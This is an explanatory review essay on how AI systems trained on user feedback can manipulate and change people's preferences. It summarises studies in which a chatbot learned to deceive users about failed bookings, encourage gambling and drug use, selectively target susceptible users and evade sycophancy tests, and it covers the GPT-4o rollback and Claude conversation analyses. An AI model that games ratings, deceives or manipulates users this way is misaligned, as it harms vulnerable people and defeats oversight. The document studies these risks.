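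Someone who thinks Diana is entitled to an evening on the sofa will see less contrast between the stories, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge the worry about paternalism. But the argument needs only one pair of stories that have the same numbers and deserve different treatment. Such pairs are easy to find because the tests in Elster's debate depend on whether the person knew what was happening, could have stopped it or was given good reasons, and Bob's table includes none of this.

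An obvious objection is that the model leaves out relevant facts, such as that the conspiracy videos deceived Bob and that Diana had asked for a trainer. Carroll and colleagues accept that the result depends partly on missing information, but doubt that anyone could collect everything relevant and express it as scores. A designer could add a label for deception and make the objective avoid it, but someone would then have to make the moral judgment about which videos deserve the label. That may be manageable for a single product with a few known risks, such as a fitness app. It is much harder for a social media feed, which can influence people's hobbies, holidays and politics at once.

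### Later proposals

The 2024 framework gives people no direct way to say how they want their own preferences to change. Bob can score a video, but not how it changed him. Carroll and colleagues suggested that future work allow scores for such changes. Kanwal and Tran take up the idea in their 2026 framework, which builds on the dynamic-reward process. They ask that changes in a person's values be ones the person endorses on reflection.

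They also divide preferences into layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. Someone might want another video now, be trying to sleep more, and see herself as a person who keeps her promises. A single θ reduces all of these to one score. Separate layers would let a developer treat a passing craving for conspiracy videos differently from a change in how Bob sees himself. But they wouldn't entirely solve the problem, because a thoroughly converted Bob may endorse his new outlook on reflection.

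Kanwal and Tran raise two further difficulties for the framework, one of which concerns the scores. They review research in which people's expressed preferences depend on whether they are asked to choose, rate or price the options, and in which people judge a medical treatment more favourably when they hear its survival rate rather than its death rate. Carroll and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that everyone's scores are known. But if asking people about their preferences partly creates those preferences, there may be no settled score of +100 or −100 to discover.

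The other difficulty is deciding what counts as inaction. Kanwal and Tran argue that no system which structures people's choices is neutral. A feed has to show something, so "doing nothing" can only mean showing a default that a designer picked. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues count honest news as doing nothing, and admit this is somewhat arbitrary. Their definition of influence and their natural-shifts, constrained and ParetoUD objectives all depend on such choices. A company that took its existing feed as the default would pass the test of unambiguous desirability by changing nothing, whatever effect that feed was already having on its users. ParetoUD would require a change only if some other feed were better for at least one of a user's possible selves and worse for none.

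Other recent work argues against holding people's values fixed. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) calls for alignment theories that treat values as changing over the long term, in settings where many AI systems interact. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that anchoring people to their current values may prevent the experiences through which values often change. It also points out that people are more likely to trust a model closely aligned with them, which gives the model more power to shape their values. An assistant that had learned Bob's views perfectly might therefore be the most able to change them.

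## Chatbots trained on thumbs-up ratings: a simulation and the GPT-4o release

Carroll and colleagues worked out what a system would do to Bob if it found the best-scoring policy, but real training might never find that policy. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what training does in practice by training a well-behaved chatbot on ratings from simulated users. The chatbot learned to earn higher ratings by encouraging users' worst ideas and lying to them. The following spring, OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT that it had trained partly on ratings from real users.

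### Training on simulated users

The researchers used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that already had safety training. It held four kinds of short conversation, and in each it could earn good ratings by doing something harmful.

| Conversation | What the user brings | What earns good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A harmful urge, such as gambling, drinking or theft | Support for the urge | To encourage it and leave out the consequences |
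| Booking | A request for a ticket, table or room, which fails without the user seeing the error | Not mentioning the error | To pretend the booking worked, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice | Doubts about doing something risky | A good experience after doing it | To play down the risks |
| Politics | A question that reveals the user's views | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

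Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a more capable model, wrote about 128,000 opening situations, so the chatbot never trained on the same one twice. In each round of training, the chatbot gave one or two replies per conversation, and another model played the user and rated them from 1 to 10. The score was an average of the possible ratings, weighted by how likely the rating model was to give each one. If it had a 70% chance of giving an 8 and a 30% chance of giving a 6, the score was 7.4.

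The researchers treated the best-scoring sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-scoring sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained the chatbot with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which makes replies like the good ones more likely and replies like the bad ones less likely. This method needs only single replies marked good or bad, whereas standard RLHF needs compared pairs. The updated chatbot then held new conversations, and the researchers repeated the process until its ratings stopped rising.

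Before this training, the chatbot behaved well except in some of the advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. The chatbot's replies varied at random and training favoured those that scored well, without any step that searched for ways to manipulate people.

In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit wondered about taking medicine from work, selling it for betting money and replacing it when she won. The trained chatbot called her plan clever and assured her that nobody would notice. When the booking tool failed for someone who wanted to attend a film festival, the chatbot invented a $50 weekend pass. A simulated transplant patient asked about skipping a dose of an anti-rejection drug, and the chatbot replied that one missed dose wouldn't make a huge difference. The patient skipped it and later told the chatbot that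 doing so felt amazing.

Some of the behaviour spread to other kinds of conversation. For example, a chatbot trained only on the advice conversations also lied consistently about bookings.

Williams and colleagues also asked the trained chatbots to write out their reasoning before replying. The reasoning occasionally included a plan to exploit the user, but far more often it included a justification of the harmful reply as good for the user. In one case, the justification was that a man three days clean of methamphetamine needed a small dose to stay awake at work and keep his job. A developer who searched such reasoning for signs of bad intent would miss most of the harmful replies.

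### Targeting susceptible users

Many people who talk to a therapist would rather hear a hard truth than approval of an urge they know is harmful. Williams and colleagues therefore added simulated users who rated honest advice highly. They also gave each user a short note, like those an assistant's memory feature might keep. The notes implied that users who would reward encouragement were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions.

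Even when only 2% of users were susceptible in this way, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. The researchers show this with two versions of Mateo, a restaurant owner who shouts at his staff and his wife and wants to stop. Both versions send the same message and differ only in the character traits in their notes. The chatbot praises one Mateo, who is open to feedback, for facing his problem and offers to explore its causes with him. It tells the other, who is suggestible, that his staff and family are weak and that he should shout at them more often.

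Some invented ratings show why training has this effect. Suppose susceptible users rate encouragement 9 and honest advice 4, while everyone else rates encouragement 2 and honest advice 8. If 2% of users are susceptible, the average rating is 7.92 when everyone gets honest advice and 2.14 when everyone gets encouragement. Encouraging only the susceptible users raises the average to 8.02, the highest possible. A company that saw its average rating rise from 7.92 to 8.02 would probably take this for an ordinary improvement.

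The chatbot also learned to target susceptible users without notes describing them as gullible. In one follow-up experiment, half the users were susceptible and the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour. The chatbot learned to target people who liked red, and it learned this faster than it had with the notes about gullibility. In another follow-up, there were no notes and the opening messages were identical, so the chatbot could distinguish users only by how the conversation went. It made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% with the others.

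Such mistakes limit how much targeting can raise ratings. With the invented ratings, encouragement gets an expected rating of 2 + 7p and honest advice gets 8 − 4p, where p is the chatbot's estimate of the probability that a user is susceptible. Encouragement therefore gets the higher expected rating only when p is above 6/11, or about 55%. If few users are susceptible and the chatbot has no information about them, honest advice gets higher ratings on average. Memory features and long conversations provide the information needed to identify the susceptible users.

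### Tests that missed the change

Williams and colleagues ran their trained chatbots through two standard tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. One sycophancy test checks whether a user's stated opinion affects how accurately the chatbot answers quiz questions. The other checks whether the chatbot's feedback on a poem, argument or solution depends on what the user says about the work. Higher scores are worse on all three tests.

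| Chatbot | Sycophantic answers | Sycophantic feedback | Toxic language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users susceptible | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% susceptible | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, with added safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

The chatbot that had learned to target 2% of its users scored about the same as the original, and the one that lied about bookings scored exactly the same. The test questions contained no notes about gullible users and no failed bookings, so they rarely triggered these behaviors.

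The chatbot that scored best at avoiding sycophantic answers and toxic language was trained with extra examples of safe behaviour, but it still encouraged harmful urges in the therapy conversations. Adding such examples helped little, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations before each round of training, which worked better, but unevenly. This stopped the chatbot from lying about having made a booking, but it learned to discourage people from booking instead, for example by warning the person going to the film festival that subtitles can be tiring.

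### How far the simulation can be trusted

A model simulated the users, following prompts that described how a certain kind of person would react. The experiment shows what training does with this kind of feedback, but not how many real people would give it. Williams and colleagues reply that the feedback only has to be realistic for a small minority, since 2% was enough. This is a good defence of the therapy result. Realism of the feedback also matters less in the booking conversations, because no user could see the error and anyone might thank a chatbot for a booking it hadn't made. But the booking tool failed every time, unlike a real one.

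The advice conversations are the least convincing. Williams and colleagues call them "an unrealistic setup", because users who take the harmful action then have a good time and give better ratings. In real life, many of those users would be ill, in debt or angry with the chatbot.

Real feedback is also much scarcer. An eighth of the simulated conversations got a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, whereas at Meta only about one chatbot message in a thousand gets a Love reaction. But a large company has far more conversations to learn from.

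Harmful behaviour also increased when the researchers repeated the training on Google's Gemma-2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. All of these models are small and old by late-2026 standards. Newer models may have stronger safety training or be better at recognising who is susceptible, and the experiment gives no reason to expect one rather than the other. It also provides little evidence about longer conversations. Training on conversations of up to ten steps was unstable and did not produce significantly more harm than training on one or two.

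### Newer models and real people

Training in the simulation favours bad advice only because some users reward it. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, checked whether real people do the same. They took three datasets in which people had picked the best of two or more replies, and used a language model to grade how far each reply validated what the user had said. In a dataset of crowdworkers' judgements, the preferred reply was more validating than its rival more often than it was less validating, by 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from users of Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, and only 1.5 points in a dataset designed to capture diverse values across five countries.

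Much of this preference was reasonable, because people often liked agreement when the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple explanation that human feedback teaches flattery because people generally prefer it. But when a user made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more validating reply by 23.4 points. The crowdworkers favoured it by only 3.4 points, and the international group slightly favoured the less validating one. A weak average preference for validation isn't very reassuring if a small group of users is enough to teach a chatbot harmful behaviour.

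The team also tested how 14 models respond to information about the user. Putting a matching profile of the user just before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by almost 7 percentage points, which shows that notes like Mateo's can change how newer models answer. The team tested finished models, so the result doesn't show that training on ratings caused the agreement.

Other studies have looked at how real people respond to chatbots. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated sycophantic replies as better and were more willing to use the model again. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of ratings for Anthropic's assistant Claude, conversations that could disempower the user got a thumbs-up more often than average. Williams and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Wen and others, in which RLHF taught models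 to persuade human evaluators that wrong answers were right. In the simulation, a model trains on its users' ratings, talks to them again and trains on the results. None of these studies repeated that full loop with real people, which Williams and colleagues say would be expensive and, with conversations like theirs, possibly unethical.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI ran part of that loop in a commercial product when it updated GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, in April 2025. During reinforcement learning, the company scores each reply on several signals, including whether it is correct, helpful and safe. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said such a signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

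OpenAI later concluded that the changes in the update had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal gives an honest reply 8 and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give the honest reply 5 and the flattering one 8. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the honest reply scores higher, by 7.4 to 6.4. If it has half the weight, the flattering reply scores higher, by 7 to 6.5, even though the primary signal's own scores haven't changed.

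Before the release, most of OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. Those signals were weaker evidence than they seemed, because the company's user tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things. A model that had learned to please raters was likely to do well in them whether or not its answers were better.

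The release began on Thursday, 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The simulated therapist had done much the same in a cruder form. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

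The case is weaker evidence against thumbs-up ratings than many retellings suggest. The update also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own but may have contributed to the sycophancy when combined with the others. It thought user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. Neither of its two public accounts compares the update with a version that lacked only the ratings signal, so nobody outside the company can say how much difference the ratings made.

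In its earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That might penalize flattery that people soon tire of, but it could also increase the reward for lasting influence, as a longer horizon did with Bob. The same account said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If 2% of them were susceptible in the way the simulated users were, that would be ten million people.

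### Love reactions at Meta

Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* reports the kind of comparison that OpenAI's accounts lack. Meta engineers trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight training gave to predicted Love reactions, then tested each version on at least a million prompts from the public.

| Weight on Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
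|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Love reactions were very rare to begin with, so the 28% rise took them only from about 100 to 128 in every 100,000 messages. The 9.7% figure is quite uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 19%. The engineers write that their method raised reactions while maintaining helpfulness and safety, but the version with the 28% rise lost a sixth of its helpfulness score. They judged the middle version the better balance.

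The most visible change was in tone. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and Love reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The chatbot also learned to say goodbye. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have one. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who hadn't finished, and both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. The chatbot had picked up a habit that went with hearts in its training data, which a system trained to hold people's attention would be unlikely to learn.

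The reward model had more serious faults than favoring farewells. It sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, since people seldom react with a heart when a chatbot refuses a request, and it was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. Meta compensated by using separate reward models for helpfulness and safety.

The engineers chose Love reactions because they correlated with users coming back. When the share of a new user's messages that got a Love reaction was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. The same difference in thumbs-up reactions was associated with 5% higher odds. These correlations don't show that a chatbot that collects more Love reactions will keep more users.

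Smaller companies have also said publicly that they train on users' reactions. In 2023, Chai Research, which runs a chatbot app, described training for engagement with millions of users. Williams and colleagues observe that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm happened on some of the few platforms publicly known to train this way. They think the training could explain the chatbot's behaviour in one of these cases, but they could not test this because they had no access to the models.

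Much less is public about the largest assistants of 2026. In 2025, OpenAI described thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a regular part of how it taught its models, but did not say how much weight they had. No major company appears to have published that figure for its current assistant. The presence of thumbs buttons doesn't show that a company trains its assistant on the ratings, since it may use them only to find faults or compare versions.

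### Exploiting preferences and changing them

Suppose Ines shows an assistant her screenplay. She has always enjoyed praise, so it calls the script brilliant, and she gives the reply a thumbs-up. The assistant has exploited a preference she already had. If she believes the praise and quits her job to make the film, the assistant has changed a belief and an action. Her preferences have changed only if a year of such praise makes her want flattering readers rather than honest ones, so that she would choose a flatterer even if she knew exactly what each would tell her.

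Williams and colleagues distinguish two effects that discussions of chatbots often conflate. They call what their chatbots did "feedback gaming", and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting effects, such as changes in a user's preferences or values. They admit that the mathematics could describe their results either way. In the 2024 framework, a user's state of mind θ changes both when she comes to believe wrongly that she has a hotel room and when she comes to love conspiracy videos.

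| Case | Exploited existing preferences | Changed beliefs or actions | Changed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy and politics | Yes, in simulated users | Not tested | Not tested |
| Booking | Yes, in simulated users | Yes, in simulated users | Not tested |
| Advice | Yes, in simulated users | Yes, in simulated users | Not tested |
| GPT-4o update | Probably | Plausible, but nobody published measurements | No evidence |
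| Love reactions | Yes, in real users | Not tested | Not tested |

The advice conversations come closest to a change of preference. A real transplant patient who felt wonderful after skipping a dose might come to prefer life without the drug. But the simulation ends with the patient's report, and the researchers had arranged for the experience to be good. People had only a few days with the full release of GPT-4o, so their preferences had little time to change. The model probably satisfied a liking for agreement that they already had.

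Exploiting an existing preference can cause serious harm, as when the pharmacist loses her job over the missing medicine or a traveller arrives at a hotel to find no booking. Such harms are easy to judge because the person's earlier and later selves would probably agree about them. But a training penalty for preference change would not prevent them. The pharmacist wanted permission to gamble both before and after the conversation, so the measured change in her preferences would be zero.

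## Claude conversations and controlled trials: do assistants change what people value

The pharmacist with the gambling scheme was a simulated user, but real people also ask assistants whether they are in the right and what they should do. Researchers have studied the effects on them in two ways. One team searched many real conversations for signs that Claude had distorted people's judgement. Others ran experiments in which people talked to different chatbots and then answered questions about themselves. The real conversations show how people use an assistant when nobody has given them a task, but researchers can tell what the assistant caused only from the experiments.

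### Beliefs, value judgements and actions

In *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain of Anthropic, with Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, looked for three kinds of distortion. Suppose Ines tells Claude about a quarrel with her sister over who should look after their father.

- Her beliefs become distorted if Claude assures her that her sister is manipulating her, which is false, and she accepts it.
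- Her value judgements become distorted if she has always put family first, Claude tells her that her own peace of mind matters more, and she starts judging the quarrel by a standard that isn't hers.
- Her actions become distorted if Claude writes a message breaking off contact and she sends it, although it doesn't reflect what she cares about.

By values, the researchers mean guiding principles that apply across many situations, as opposed to shallow preferences. A taste for thrillers wouldn't count.

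The researchers also distinguish potential distortion from actual distortion. A conversation has potential for distortion if it is of a kind that could lead to one of these results, for example because the user hands a moral judgement over to Claude. They compare this to a visit to the doctor, who controls the treatment and much of what the patient knows about it, so the potential for harm exists even if the doctor behaves perfectly.

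### What 1.5 million conversations contained

The sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical requests. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the remaining conversations' potential for each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. Where the potential was moderate or severe, it also checked for signs of actual distortion, such as regret or actions based on a false belief. Anthropic's summary of the research gives approximate rates for potential distortion.

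| Distortion of | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 (0.076%) | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None detected |
| Actions | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% |

The last column corresponds to about 720 conversations for beliefs and 270 for actions. The 95% intervals are narrow (0.045–0.052% and 0.016–0.021%), but they account only for sampling error, not for the model's mistakes. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of human ratings. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a model that rated every severe case as moderate would pass it. Sharma and colleagues also warn against treating the rates as precise.

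Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, the highest rate of any topic, and in under 1% of those about software. Claude distorted beliefs more often by endorsing something the user already suspected, typically about what another person was thinking, than by inventing facts, which it seldom did. In severe cases it confirmed users' beliefs that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. Some users then ended relationships or sent confrontational messages, and most continued to believe what Claude had told them. Distorted actions mainly involved messages to partners, former partners and relatives. Users sent what Claude had drafted, then came back to say they regretted it and that it hadn't sounded like them.

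In conversations with potential for distorted value judgements, Claude often judged someone's character, for instance by calling a partner toxic. Users had nearly always asked for these judgements and rarely argued with them.

### Why transcripts seldom reveal a changed value

Claude Opus 4.5 identified 7,883 conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted value judgements, but found no signs of actual distortion in any of them. It found such signs in about 10% of conversations with the same levels of potential for distorted beliefs, and in about 2% of those for distorted actions. If signs of distorted value judgements had appeared as often as signs of distorted actions, there would have been around 160 cases, so sampling chance can't explain why it found none.

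A better explanation is that the three distortions leave different evidence. A reader can often recognise a false belief by comparing it with what is plausible, and a regretted message when the sender complains about it. A reader can recognise a distorted value judgement only if the user notices it and says so in the same conversation. People may notice much later, as Sharma and colleagues point out, just as some realise only after years in a relationship that they have lost themselves in it. Someone who has fully adopted a new value may never see a reason to complain.

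The researchers also examined each conversation separately. If Ines gradually came to care less about her family over fifty conversations, each one could look normal. The zero therefore shows that people hardly ever tell Claude, in the same conversation, that it has led them away from their values, but it is weak evidence about how often Claude does so.

### Which conversations users approve of

To find out what users thought of such conversations, the researchers used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. People tend to give feedback on conversations they found very good or very bad, so the rates in this sample don't apply to ordinary use.

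Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion of any of the three kinds. When distortion had actually occurred, approval was still above average if users had adopted false beliefs, but well below average if their value judgements or actions had become distorted. The sample includes some actual distortion of value judgements, so the method can detect it when users make it clear.

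Anthropic describes this as a gap between how people see these conversations at the time and how they experience them afterwards. That may be right, but the figures make the evidence for it look stronger than it is. Regret was one of the signs used to classify a conversation as actual distortion of value judgements or actions, so the classification was bound to pick out unhappy users. People who acted against their values without noticing may have been as satisfied as those who adopted false beliefs.

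The ratings also apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Still, a company that trained on these ratings would reward the conversations in which users adopted a false belief, and would get a warning mainly from users who had already realised something was wrong.

### A reward model that was nearly indifferent

Companies don't usually train on raw ratings alone, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 3,600 conversations that invited a distorting reply, for example by asking the assistant to confirm a dubious claim, and kept the 360 that had most readily produced one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged which supported distortion.

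In this test, called best-of-N sampling, the researchers take N replies, keep the one the reward model scores highest, and see how the results change as N grows. Suppose half of the replies to Ines tell her outright that her sister is toxic. If that didn't affect the scores, the reward model would select such a reply half the time, whether it chose from two replies or 32. If it always scored such replies below the others, it would select one only when all N replies called her sister toxic.

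The real reward model behaved much more like the indifferent one. As N grew, the share of distorting replies did not change substantially. This is better than the users' ratings would suggest, since those favoured conversations with potential for distortion. But training against this reward model would do little to remove the problem, at least on these deliberately difficult prompts. If a company added a signal based on users' ratings, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, even a small weight on it might lead training to favour distorting replies.

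The judging was also unreliable. Some pairs of replies gave identical advice but got different verdicts because one reply added that the user knew best. A reward model that learned to score such phrases higher would improve its results on this test without making the advice less influential.

### Authentic values and the wish to defer

Whether a value judgement counts as distorted depends on what the user authentically values, and a transcript seldom shows that. The debate about adaptive preferences showed that authenticity is hard to establish even when a person's whole history is known. The researchers therefore measure the potential for distortion, which only requires observing whether users hand their judgements over to the assistant.

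Sharma and colleagues' rating scale assumes a particular view of good advice. The best rating goes to conversations in which Claude helps users clarify their own values and offers several perspectives without imposing a judgement. The researchers relate this to the psychotherapist Carl Rogers's work, which aimed to help clients rediscover what mattered to them. But some people go to a priest or an older sister to be told what is right. The researchers accept that deference is often harmless, but their scale still rates regular requests for moral verdicts as moderate potential for distortion.

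They acknowledge that the high ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". If Ines has always liked firm advice and would still want it after thinking it over, Claude has satisfied one of her preferences. Anthropic stresses in its summary that users asked for the verdicts and scripts they received, which gives this reading some support.

A wish to defer can't excuse everything in the sample. People who ask whether their family is spying on them want a true answer, even if a false one pleases them. People who regretted sending messages Claude wrote for them evidently didn't want to defer that much. Ines might also have trusted her own judgement before she spent a year asking Claude about everything. Her wish to defer would then itself be an induced preference change. To distinguish this from a lifelong liking for advice, researchers would have to measure the wish before and after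 people started using an assistant.

### Flattery and the willingness to apologise

Myra Cheng, Cinoo Lee and colleagues tested the effects of flattery in three experiments with 2,405 American participants. *Science* published the final version of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* in March 2026. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people each recalled a conflict from their lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half got a chatbot that endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models, and the rest got one that didn't.

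Afterwards, people who had talked to the flattering chatbot felt more strongly that they had been in the right, by 1.03 points on a seven-point scale (95% interval 0.81 to 1.26). They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 0.49 points (0.22 to 0.75), and rated the quality of the chatbot's replies 9% higher. In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a single reply. The effect on willingness to repair the relationship was two to three times as large in those experiments. It made no significant difference whether the reply was warm or machine-like, or whether people thought a human had written it.

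The study compared two chatbots, so part of the gap may have come from the more critical one making people doubt themselves. The flattery could still be harmful, but less of the gap would then be due to it. In the imagined conflicts, the critical reply agreed with online readers who had judged the person to be in the wrong. The Claude researchers treat such moral verdicts from an AI as a risk to people's values, yet here they left participants more willing to make amends.

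The experiments measured who people believed was right and whether they intended to act on that belief. Ines may value her sister as much as ever and still not apologise, because she now thinks she did nothing wrong. Cheng and colleagues found that the flattering chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which could change people's beliefs and intentions without changing what they care about. They measured the effect immediately after a single conversation, so its duration is unknown.

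### Four weeks with a friendly chatbot

A longer trial comes closer to measuring preferences. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues asked 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made the model, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, warmer or colder by adding or subtracting a pattern in its internal activity. The warm, "relationship-seeking" versions joked, claimed to have feelings and expressed interest in the user, while the cold versions were formal and distant.

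The researchers wanted to know whether liking and wanting would diverge. In addiction research, liking is the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting is the drive to repeat it. A smoker may come to enjoy cigarettes less but still want them just as much.

After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Attachment, however, grew. People who talked to the warm versions reported 6.04 points more sadness when conversations ended, and this difference widened over the month. At the end, they also intended more strongly to seek AI companionship in future, by 5.83 points (3.20 to 8.46) after adjusting for their answers at the start. In a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, the warm versions had no significant effect on this intention a month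 later.

Using the warm versions for four weeks had no detectable benefit for emotional or social health. The estimated difference in emotional health was zero, with an interval of ±0.05 standard deviations.

Kirk and colleagues classify 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because their attachment grew while their liking fell. However, 68% of all participants became more attached and 41% came to like the AI less, so about 28% would show both changes if the two were unrelated. The randomised comparison is more informative. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern.

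Sadness at the end of a conversation is also an imperfect measure of wanting, because it rose mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose access. The intention to seek AI company is closer to a preference as defined here, since it concerns what people would choose in future. Some of the difference may come from the cold versions putting people off, and nobody checked whether participants later acted on their intentions. But this is the best evidence so far that regular use of a friendly assistant gives people a new or stronger preference, in this case for AI company.

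*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a second trial, in which participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Some had to discuss personal matters, some had to avoid them, and others could talk about anything. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would choose an AI, and whether they would choose a human, to talk to about personal issues. The paper reports that emotional support from the AI shifted these preferences even when people hadn't chosen to seek it. As with Ines and her thrillers, part of this shift could be discovery, because someone who has never confided in a chatbot can't know what it is like.

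### Measuring values directly

Someone can come to prefer an AI's company without caring any less about family or fairness. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot could be used to change people's moral judgements. Their 53 participants in Hong Kong used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then discussed some of the cases with a chatbot instructed to change their ratings, and others with a neutral one.

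When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98, and it was 6.81 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67, although that comparison included only 26 people. Ratings of the cases discussed with the neutral chatbot hardly changed. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, so the researchers infer that participants didn't notice the persuasion.

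The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to become less extreme when people rate again, which could explain the shift. The average change in the neutral cases would not reveal this effect, because those cases mixed high and low ratings and the changes would cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out. But despite the paper's title, they measured verdicts on particular acts, and a person can be persuaded to excuse one manager without caring less about fairness. The chatbot was also instructed to persuade, whereas ordinary assistants usually are not.

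In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) measured values themselves, using a standard questionnaire that asks people how similar they are to someone who cares about, say, success or helping others. The 200 American participants advised strangers on three real dilemmas, each between personal interests and obligations to other people. One concerned a better job in a city where the stranger's partner didn't want to live. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 participants talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while the other 50 read a fixed text by an AI. The chatbots' instructions, which named no values, were to help people think without recommending anything.

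After the conversation, people gave more weight to personal values, such as achievement, relative to social ones. Compared with the readers, the shift was 0.43 points for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini on a six-point scale, or between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations. It came mainly from people rating their own success and status as more important, while their stated concern for others fell little. Their ratings of the chatbot didn't significantly predict the size of their shift.

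The shift had disappeared by the end of the third dilemma, which people worked through without AI in about six minutes. Rahman and colleagues conclude that the conversations changed which values people were thinking about most, but probably not their underlying priorities. The conversations also took several minutes longer than the reading, so extra time thinking about the dilemma may have contributed to the shift.

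A passing shift like this isn't a change of preference, which has to be a standing disposition, but it could still affect a decision. If Ines accepts a job while the chat window is open, she will have to live with a choice she might have made differently an hour later. A temporary change of emphasis can also look like a change of values in experiments that question people only once, straight after a conversation.

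Values questionnaires can detect longer-lasting effects. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which one 30-minute exercise, designed to make people care more about others, still had a detectable effect four weeks later. The lasting effects of assistants found in these trials so far concern attachment, intended use and judgments about particular cases. None of the trials measured people's general values before and after weeks of ordinary use. A trial could test whether such use changes those values by using Kirk and colleagues' four-week design with an ordinary assistant, giving the values questionnaire at the start and end, and following up some months later.

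## Ways to train on feedback from people the system has influenced

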